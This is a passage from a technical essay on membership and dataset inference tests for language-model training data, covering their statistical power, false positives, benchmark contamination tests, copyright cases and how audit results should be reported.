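The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The researchers inserted one document from each pair once. To check that the documents were new, they searched the training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. If insertion had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times. No set of flips gave a mean difference as large as the observed one.

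The same data were poor evidence about individual documents. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to only 16.5%, and most of that gain came from short, formulaic StackExchange posts. The researchers also used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to list suspected members, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. When half the candidates were members and each kind of document was screened separately, they found 593 of the 1,000 inserted StackExchange posts but only about 4 of the 1,982 inserted arXiv papers. Dividing each paper's score by its estimated standard error raised the number of arXiv papers found to 48. When members made up 5% of the candidates or less, they found no arXiv papers with either score.

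How many pairs a collection test needs depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Official run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Model released before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

Changing the order of the data adds little noise, so the run with another seed was almost as good as the exact counterfactual. The earlier model is much easier to obtain, but it was trained on none of the 50 billion tokens, so its scores differ from the audited model's for many reasons unrelated to the inserted documents.

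Repeated exposure made even single documents detectable. These are the results for arXiv papers:

| Copies inserted | Average effect per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect reached 0.726 with 32 copies. The detection rates are imprecise because each number of copies above one had only about 100 pairs.

Most commercial models are trained further to follow instructions, and that training weakened the evidence without removing it. The researchers applied the official recipe to their own model and the released run. The average effect fell by only 11%, but it varied more between documents, and the AUC fell to 0.697. By the formula above, a collection test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13.

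Thirteen pairs is close to a best case. The researchers matched the documents before a coin toss, which no publisher can do for articles that are already online. The reference run used a different seed but exactly the same data, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. The experiment covers one billion-parameter model and one stage of its training. The researchers chose the reference ratio in advance but added the collection-level tests, separate thresholds and standardised score later.

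About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, which probably explains why arXiv papers that were never inserted also gained 0.042 per token. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with StackExchange non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. The gain largely cancelled out within each pair because both documents came from the same source.

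### Dataset inference

A publisher without matched pairs can compare two groups of texts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proposed a test for an author who has published work and also has private texts of the same kind, such as rejected drafts. It works as follows:

1. Divide both the published and the private texts into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for each text in part A, including loss, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models.
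3. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores whether a text is published (0) or private (1).
4. Apply the fitted weights to part B, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the published texts have a lower average than the private ones.

The regression is useful because no single score worked on every kind of text. Fitting it on part A leaves part B for a fair test. But the regression will use any difference between the two groups that affects the scores, whether or not training caused it. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train on the published texts, but the t-test only checks whether the published texts have a lower average score than the private ones. It is a valid test of that hypothesis only if published texts would score like the private ones when the developer had not trained on them.

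Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B with the official training and validation parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each part, the p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 sources and often as low as 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough.

A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ with two groups of 1,000 means their average scores were about half a standard deviation apart. That corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.64 for a single text, which is surprisingly high for pre-training data. Tests on fairer splits of the Pile's data have since found almost no signal in smaller Pythia models. Combining 52 scores and using a larger model may explain part of the gap, but differences between the Pile's official splits, such as uneven removal of duplicates, may also have contributed.

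To look for false positives, they compared two random groups of 500 validation texts from each source, and no p-value fell below 0.1. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They repeated each test with ten random divisions of the data and combined the p-values as

combined p-value = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value can never be smaller than the largest of the ten. Even ten p-values of 0.05, each significant at the 10% level, combine to 0.40. The rule protects against false accusations, but it also makes a clean check less informative about the underlying t-test. The two groups were also drawn at random from the same pool, so the check could not test whether an author's drafts are a fair comparison for the published work.

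Many owners have no suitable private texts. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a collection may no longer be available to supply more. Where drafts do exist, they are open to Zhang and colleagues' objections that editing makes the published version different from the draft and that publication changes the rest of the web.

### False positives in dataset inference

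Researchers had already found false positives in the original 2021 version of dataset inference, which tested whether someone had stolen an image classifier or its training data. The test compared the owner's private images with public ones by measuring how much random noise it took to change the classifier's label for each image. Training images tend to lie further from the boundary between labels, so they usually need more noise.

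Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, split the CIFAR-10 training images at random between an owner and an innocent developer, and trained a classifier on each half. Using only ten of the owner's images, dataset inference wrongly classified the innocent developer's model as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100, the p-value was about 0.01. *MOVE* (2022) also trained classifiers on separate halves of CIFAR-10, and dataset inference gave a false positive in every case.

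The original evaluation missed this problem, probably because its innocent classifier was trained on the public comparison images. That would make the public images look more like training data and hide any tendency toward false positives.

Szyller and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model, in which false positives become rarer as the owner reveals more images. With their real classifiers, however, revealing more images, up to 100, made the false accusation more confident. A systematic difference would have this effect, because averaging over more images makes it clearer. Training the scoring model on more data or making it larger did not solve the problem.

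These results do not carry over directly to language models, because the 2024 test uses different scores and explicitly requires comparison texts from the same distribution. But a small violation of that requirement can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues applied the 2024 test to a blogger's held-out posts, they found a significant rate of false positives, and the difference between the two sets of posts grew as they took more passages from each post.

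Later versions have reduced one kind of error but increased another. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested Zhao and colleagues' version, which generates its comparison texts, on benchmark-sized sets. That version was right in only 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly all the sets that the developers had used, because the difference between real and generated text hid the effect of training. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method meant to work without token probabilities. In one set of tests, the method made no false accusations at a threshold of 0.1 but missed 32% of the member collections. In another, it found more members but falsely flagged one collection on each of two GPT-Neo models. False positives were most common for Project Gutenberg books, perhaps because the method picked up their distinctive style rather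 than a trace of training.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more promising source of comparison texts. Some collections already contain random-looking codes, such as hashes. For each code, the auditor generates 127 others in the same format and uses them as the held-out set. A fair comparison requires that membership scores not separate real codes from generated ones when the model has trained on neither, and most scores met this requirement. The method applies the reasoning behind random marks to texts that are already online, but the collection must contain enough such codes. The same code may also appear elsewhere on the web, so a positive result would not show which copy the developer used.

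### The order of a benchmark

Benchmark makers can also compare different orderings of their questions, because the published order is often arbitrary. A model trained on the published file may learn that order as well as the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this effect to test for contamination in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

Their null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. If the questions are also exchangeable, every order was equally likely to be the published one, so the model should not systematically prefer it. The simplest version of the test joins the questions into one text and computes its log-probability in the published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

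p = (1 + number of random orders with a higher log-probability) / (m + 1)

If the published order ranks first against 99 random orders, the p-value is 0.01. The ranking argument is the same as for a random mark, with the order serving as the mark. The auditor needs no known non-members, because shuffling provides the comparison texts.

Very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also propose a faster test. They divide the benchmark into about 50 consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Small differences can add up across blocks, as small membership effects do across documents. But the guarantee is only approximate for a finite number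 of blocks, and an extremely small p-value relies on the far tail of the t-distribution.

To measure the power of the test, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten benchmarks of about 500 to 1,500 questions. The p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three benchmarks that appeared once, and at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for those that appeared at least ten times. In a second experiment, the test detected some benchmarks with two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. The test would probably miss a benchmark that the developer had used once, or one whose questions the developer had shuffled before training.

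The main threat to validity is a file whose order is not arbitrary. The questions in a file may be numbered, grouped by similarity or duplicated, and a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues ran the test for MMLU, a collection of 57 exams, on two models that could not have trained on it. The test flagged 14 of the 57 files for at least one of the models. They therefore excluded these files and no longer treated the combined result for the other 43 as proof.

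Across the other benchmarks and four widely used models, the only notable result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With about 30 tests, that is close to the Bonferroni-corrected threshold. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the same test to several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination in all but one. Instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Mistral all had p-values below 0.001 on the same four multilingual benchmarks. All three developers may have trained on those files, but the pattern could also arise if the files list their examples in a natural-looking order.

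A benchmark maker can remove this doubt by shuffling the questions at random before publication and recording that it did so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. A novelist can't do this because a novel's chapters have to stay in order.

### The energy test

Niu and colleagues propose a collection test that reuses the document scores they calculated for their lists of suspected members. They object that the t-test in dataset inference assumes independent texts and compares only averages. If training changes the scores of a few documents a lot and the rest hardly at all, the spread may change more clearly than the average.

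Their test compares whole distributions. They first convert each document score to a number between 0 and 1. If U and U′ are two random documents' numbers from the suspected collection, and V and V′ are two from the known non-members, the energy distance is

2 × average of |U − V| − average of |U − U′| − average of |V − V′|

The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose the suspected documents have values of 0.1 and 0.3, and the non-members have 0.5 and 0.9. The average distance between the groups is 0.5. The average distances within the groups are 0.1 and 0.2, counting each value's zero distance from itself. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

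To get a p-value, the auditor pools the documents, randomly reassigns them to the two groups many times, and counts how often the energy distance is at least as large as the observed one. With two documents in each group, there are only six assignments, and two of them give 0.7, so the p-value cannot be lower than a third. The number of assignments grows very quickly with group size.

The false-positive rate stays within its limit if all the scores are jointly exchangeable when the collection contains no members. This condition allows some dependence between documents, but not dependence found only within the suspected collection, such as that among forty versions of one news agency story.

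At the 5% level, Niu and colleagues measured how often the test rejected the null for random collections of 30 to 100 documents:

| Documents | Share that were members | Collections rejected |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, Pythia-6.9B | 50% | About 75% with 30 papers, 100% with 100 |
| Cosmopedia texts, fine-tuned model | 10% | 9% to 26% |
| Cosmopedia texts, fine-tuned model | 50% | 97% to 100% |
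| Medical answers, fine-tuned model | 50% | 100% |

In the arXiv collections where half the papers were members, the list of suspected papers included fewer than 10% of the members, even when the energy test rejected the null hypothesis for every collection. The weak result for Cosmopedia collections with 10% members is consistent with the effect of dilution calculated earlier.

The arXiv figures may overstate how well the test detects training. The members came from the Pile's training split and the known non-members from its held-out split, so any difference between the two splits would also lead to rejections. The regression behind the scores could have learned such a difference. Collections of only held-out papers would not reveal this problem, because they come from the same split as the calibration set.

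The energy test also detects differences in either direction, so it can reject the null when the suspected documents look less like training data than the known non-members do, for example because they are harder to predict. A publisher has to check which way the scores differ before treating a rejection as evidence of training. The one-sided tests by Maini and colleagues and by Oren and colleagues include this check.

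### When two sets merely differ

A developer can object that a rejection in any such comparison of texts shows only that the two sets differ. This is statistically correct. The null hypothesis of the energy test is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and the test cannot distinguish between possible causes of a difference. A smaller significance level does not help, because with enough documents even a trivial mismatch will give a tiny p-value. The publisher therefore needs a separate reason to rule out causes other than training.

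Randomisation is the strongest such reason. The coin tosses in the OLMo 2 experiment, a random shuffle of benchmark questions and the random digits of a hash all make the comparison fair before training begins. A publisher of ordinary articles has no such randomisation, so it must argue that its comparison texts match the articles in its collection. It can support that argument by repeating the test on a model that did not train on the collection, as Oren and colleagues did with BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers.

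The size of the effect can also help. Suppose the publisher finds that its articles are more predictable than the comparison texts by 0.02 per token, relative to a good reference model. A single exposure produced about that much in the OLMo 2 experiment, but never-inserted arXiv papers gained twice as much merely because the model had trained on other papers. A difference of 0.16, the average effect of eight copies, would be nearly four times that gain and much harder to explain by similar texts alone. The figures for another model could be quite different. Still, both sides can compare an estimate of the difference, with its confidence interval, to the mismatches they consider plausible. They can't do this with a p-value alone, because it also depends on the number of documents.

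## What an audit can establish in a dispute

A court has to decide whether the developer used the publisher's work. To decide this from a p-value, it also needs to know the test's power and judge how plausible the accusation was before the audit.

### From a test result to a finding

Suppose a publisher compares one article from 2019 with 999 known non-members, and nine of them score at least as high as the article. The conformal p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this result favours use over non-use:

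likelihood ratio = Pr(p ≤ 0.01, if the developer used the article) / Pr(p ≤ 0.01, if it did not)

The top of the fraction is the test's power and the bottom is its false-positive rate. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the reference ratio of Banaei and colleagues caught 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the likelihood ratio was 3.8. The court's view of the case should then change as follows:

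odds of use after the test = odds of use before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of use divided by the probability of non-use. If use was as likely as not, the odds rise from 1 to 3.8, which is a probability of 3.8/4.8, or 79%. Other starting points give other answers:

| Probability of use before the test | Probability after p ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 30% |
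| 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 97% |

If a court starts out thinking that use is as likely as not, a result of p ≤ 0.01 from a test that detects 99% of members would raise the probability of use to 99%. If the test detects only 3.8% of members, the court would have to be 96% sure of use beforehand to reach the same 99%. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a result from the weaker test would meet that standard only if the starting probability was above 21%. The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as server logs that show the developer's crawler fetching the page.

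The ratio of 3.8 is an average over all results at or below 0.01, and an article right at that limit would usually have a lower ratio. A negative result barely changes the probability of membership. The test misses 96.2% of members and correctly rejects 99% of non-members, so a probability of 50% falls only to 49.3%.

Better tests have a higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate. Banaei and colleagues caught 31.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when they standardised the score and set a separate threshold for each kind of document. A positive result from that test would raise a 50% prior probability of membership to 97%, but they had not planned the analysis in advance. A collection test with 80% power at the 5% level has a ratio of 16, but only for a claim about the whole collection. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports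 a ratio of 73 for planted marks at a 1% false-positive rate, with a 10% injection rate and a 7-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from simulations, not a real language model.

The ratio also depends on whether "did not use the article" includes training on near copies of it. In the CC-News experiment on near copies, Liu and colleagues found a median ratio of about 62 when the training data contained no near copies. With near copies present, the ratio fell to 1.00 because the test flagged absent passages as often as included ones. If the probability of use was 50% before the test, a ratio of 62 would raise it to 98%, while a ratio of 1.00 would leave it unchanged.

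### What plaintiffs have relied on

Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that more than one hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on the merits of a membership-inference test. It is less clear whether a regulator or a court elsewhere has considered one.

One reason is that the parties often argue about whether training was lawful, not whether it happened. Lawfulness is the main question in the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked the judge in September to decide on fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

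When plaintiffs have to show that a model was trained on their work, they have mostly relied on the contents of known datasets or, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on documents and the company's admissions. In May 2026 a judge let three authors proceed against Nvidia because they had plausibly alleged that the company trained a model on a dataset containing their books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

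A suit by authors against Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML seems to be the closest a US court has come to judging evidence from a model's behaviour. The case survived a motion to dismiss in April (Weld, 2026, *Judge Lets AI Copyright Claims Against Databricks Proceed*). The authors then offered an expert's opinion that a model had memorised their works. The defendants want the judge to exclude that opinion, arguing that the witness merely prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers (Mealey's, 2026, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*). The authors reply that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert (Mealey's, 2026, *Authors*).

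The court does not appear to have ruled on the expert yet. The hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial is set for 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Even a ruling for the authors would have little bearing on membership inference, because asking one model to judge another's output gives no error rate unless someone has measured how often the judging model is wrong.

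### Strike 3 v. Meta

Strike 3 Holdings and a related company own adult films, and accuse Meta of downloading them through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent to train AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes their evidence, which comes from download records. In their archive of recorded infringements, the companies found 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta that had downloaded their films 157 times between 2018 and 2025. They then looked for other addresses that behaved similarly, for example by downloading files with the same key term in their names on the same day. Altogether, they allege 6,008 downloads of at least 2,396 films.

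Meta objected that the companies had not shown that it trained any particular model on the films. The judge rejected this in June 2026 because the alleged infringement was the downloading and uploading itself. She said earlier cases against Google and MosaicML were different because the plaintiffs complained of copying during training, so they had to allege that training used their works. She also found it hard to believe that the matching downloads were a coincidence. But a judge has to accept a complaint's factual allegations at this stage, so she has not decided that Meta downloaded the films. She also left objections to the companies' method for later.

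One such objection, familiar from membership audits, would be that the companies searched for matching patterns, and a search across enough addresses and files will produce some matches by chance. An expert could estimate how many by running the same search on addresses unrelated to Meta, which would serve as a calibration set.

The case also shows why errors on a long list matter. Liu and colleagues cite it as a reason for controlling the false discovery rate, and put the potential statutory damages above $350 million, or nearly $150,000 per film. Suppose a similar plaintiff had no download records and relied on a membership test of all 2,396 films. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test would flag about 120 films even if the developer had used none, and the damages claimed for them at $150,000 each would total $18 million. If the plaintiff instead limited the false discovery rate to 10%,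 a list of 500 films might include about 50 that the developer had not used, accounting for $7.5 million of the $75 million claimed.

A court could use that bound to judge the list as a whole, but damages depend on individual works, and the bound does not show which 50 films to remove. The plaintiff could use the list to ask for disclosure, and the developer could then look up each film.

Errors can also come in clusters. Only 157 of the 6,008 alleged downloads in the Strike 3 case came from the 47 corporate addresses. The rest depend on linking other addresses to Meta, and if the link to one group of addresses is wrong, every download from that group is misattributed. A membership audit has a similar weakness when all its p-values depend on one calibration set.

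### When the training data is available

If a developer hands over its training data, an auditor can search it for the article. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over a legal search tool, the court had the memos that Ross used as training data. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the court compared the memos with Thomson Reuters' case summaries and also relied on a concession by Ross's expert.

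Searching a language model's training data is a much larger job, but it is feasible. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes to check that their documents were not in OLMo 2's training data, and had to replace 156 documents. Such a search can miss short overlaps and heavy paraphrases, so the auditor has to define what counts as a match.

A search settles the question only if the developer has produced the complete data for the right version of the model. A membership test could help check this. If the model strongly favours a random mark that appears nowhere in the data produced, some data is probably missing.

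A test might also help a plaintiff get disclosure. To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint only has to make the claim plausible, a much lower standard than proof. But under a rule quoted in the Strike 3 order, facts "merely consistent with" the plaintiff's explanation are not enough if they fit an innocent one equally well. A test with a likelihood ratio of 1.00, like the one for passages with near copies, would fail that standard however small its p-value. A ratio of 16 for a whole collection might meet it, though no judge seems to have considered the question.

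### If the developer reworded the text

Ertan and colleagues argue that membership inference alone is not sufficient evidence of copyright infringement. They imagine a prosecutor who presents a text and access to a model, an accused developer who may have reworded its training data, and a judge who cannot see that data. Because copyright protects expression and not only exact copies, they think the test should give the same result whether the developer trained on the original text or on a version with the same meaning. They call this property robustness and treat it as necessary for the reliability that US courts require of technical evidence.

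To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on texts from five sources, including arXiv, Wikipedia and PubMed. They trained some models on the original texts and others on reworded versions, then ran eight membership attacks using the originals. A bag-of-words classifier with no access to the model had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53, so the members and non-members were well matched.

With a common form of fine-tuning that uses little compute, rewording lowered the attacks' average AUC from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60. The reference ratio was again the strongest attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 12% to 20% of the texts when the models had trained on the originals, and 3% to 8% when they had trained on reworded versions. If a judge initially put the probability that a text was used in training at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 92% to 95% in the first case and 76% to 89% in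 the second. Models trained on the reworded data answered questions about the texts about as well as models trained on the originals, so the data was still useful for training. When fine-tuning updated all of the model's parameters, the attacks kept an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 despite the rewording.

These results are good evidence that a developer cannot clear itself with a negative test, but weaker evidence against relying on a positive one. Rewording makes members harder to detect, but it does not make unused texts look like members, so a threshold set on fair non-members keeps its false-positive rate. Ertan and colleagues argue that rewording shifts the scores enough to make thresholds unstable. That is a serious problem for a threshold chosen to separate members from non-members, but not for a conformal p-value, which uses only the non-members' scores under the audited model. Their standard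 of robustness is also demanding, since a positive result can be valid evidence even if a developer could have evaded the test.

Ertan and colleagues' premise that the judge cannot see the training data may also be too strong. According to the Strike 3 order, Meta had acknowledged in an earlier case that it used BitTorrent to collect training data. Ertan and colleagues did not test methods that combine scores from several rewordings of the same text, but they suggest this as future work. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to their paper. The near-copy experiments support its conclusion for a different reason, by showing that a test can identify a text as training data when the developer never used it.

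### Text that a model reproduces

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to produce a passage of the disputed work word for word. Lemley and Cooper write that this is possible for some works and some models, and they regard it as evidence that the model memorised the work from its training data.

Verbatim reproduction of a long passage is convincing evidence that a model trained on it because the passage has so many plausible alternatives. Suppose a news story leaves about three plausible choices at each token. A passage of 50 tokens then has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, plausible versions, and a model that had never seen the story would be very unlikely to produce the published one. Legal boilerplate of the same length might leave only 1.1 choices per token on average, or about 117 versions, and a model could easily produce the right one by chance. Researchers therefore look for passages that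 are both long and hard to predict. They also prefer short or random-looking prompts, because a model can copy text from a long prompt.

Zhang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a ranking test. Let P be the set of prompts that the auditor tries and U the set of plausible outputs. The test asks whether the disputed passage is the model's most likely output in U for at least one prompt. If all outputs in U were equally likely beforehand, each prompt would have a chance of 1 in |U| of putting the passage first, where |U| is the number of outputs. Trying |P| prompts then gives

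false-positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

With a million prompts, the bound for the news story is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. For the boilerplate, ten prompts already give 8.5%.

For a real passage the bound is only a rough guide, mainly because the outputs in U are never equally likely. A model trained on other reports of the same event is more likely to produce the names, figures and stock phrases that the disputed story also contains. An auditor could measure how probable the passage is under a model known not to have trained on it, but that would not establish its probability under the audited model. The size of P is easier to establish, provided that the auditor keeps every prompt, including those that failed. If the model chooses its words at random, each repeated attempt with the same prompt should count as well. These uncertainties could change the verdict for a short or formulaic passage, but they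 matter little when the bound is 10⁻¹⁸, because the true value could be a trillion times larger and still be only one in a million.

Extraction also cannot show which copy the developer used, because a model can reproduce a passage even if it was trained only on near copies of it. Failure to extract a passage is very weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, since models reproduce only some of the texts they train on.

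Extraction may also affect whether a court finds that a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find this only if the work is straightforward to extract, an outcome they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these suits, including *Bartz*.

### What an audit report must state

Nobody can check an error bound from the p-value alone. For the article from 2019, the publisher's report might contain the following:

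| Item | What the publisher reports | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the claim | This article, or any text that shares at least half of its distinct five-word sequences with it | Whether the definition covers texts that the publisher does not own |
| Null hypothesis | The training data contained neither the article nor such a near copy | Whether the test was calibrated for this null |
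| Source of randomness | The choice of comparison articles, with the model held fixed | Whether the conclusion wrongly refers to training runs |
| Origin of the non-members | 999 reports from 2019 that appeared only in print | Whether they resemble the online article, and whether anyone put them on the web |
| Rule fixed in advance | Reference ratio, with an accusation if p ≤ 0.01, in a dated file | Whether the date is earlier than the first query |
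| All tests run | One article, one score and one model version | Whether the query logs show any others |

The list of tests is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. If the publisher had run independent tests on 20 unused articles and reported only the smallest p-value, the chance of that value being 0.01 or less would be about 18%. The report should also separate planned analyses from later ones, as Banaei and colleagues do.

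Liu and colleagues, in their study of near copies, say that an auditor who makes a claim about the exact record should also report the test's false-positive rate and power, both with and without near copies in the training data. If that doesn't settle whether the exact record was in the training data, they suggest relying on outside evidence, such as a signed list of the data's contents.

The wording of the conclusion has to match these entries. An unsound version would be:

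> "Our test shows with 99% certainty that the developer trained on our article."

This turns a p-value into a probability of guilt, and it claims the exact article when the test covered near copies too. A sound version of the same result would be:

> "The article scored higher than 990 of 999 comparison articles (p = 0.01). If the training data contained neither the article nor a near copy, and if the article is comparable to the other 999, the chance of a rank this high was at most 1%. That 1% is not the probability that the developer is innocent. In a study of a small open model, a similar test flagged 3.8% of the texts used in training and 1% of texts that were not. We do not know what share of training texts our test would flag on this model."

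The sound version is much less dramatic, and a lawyer might prefer to leave out its last two sentences. But without them, a judge cannot know that the likelihood ratio may be closer to 4 than to 100.
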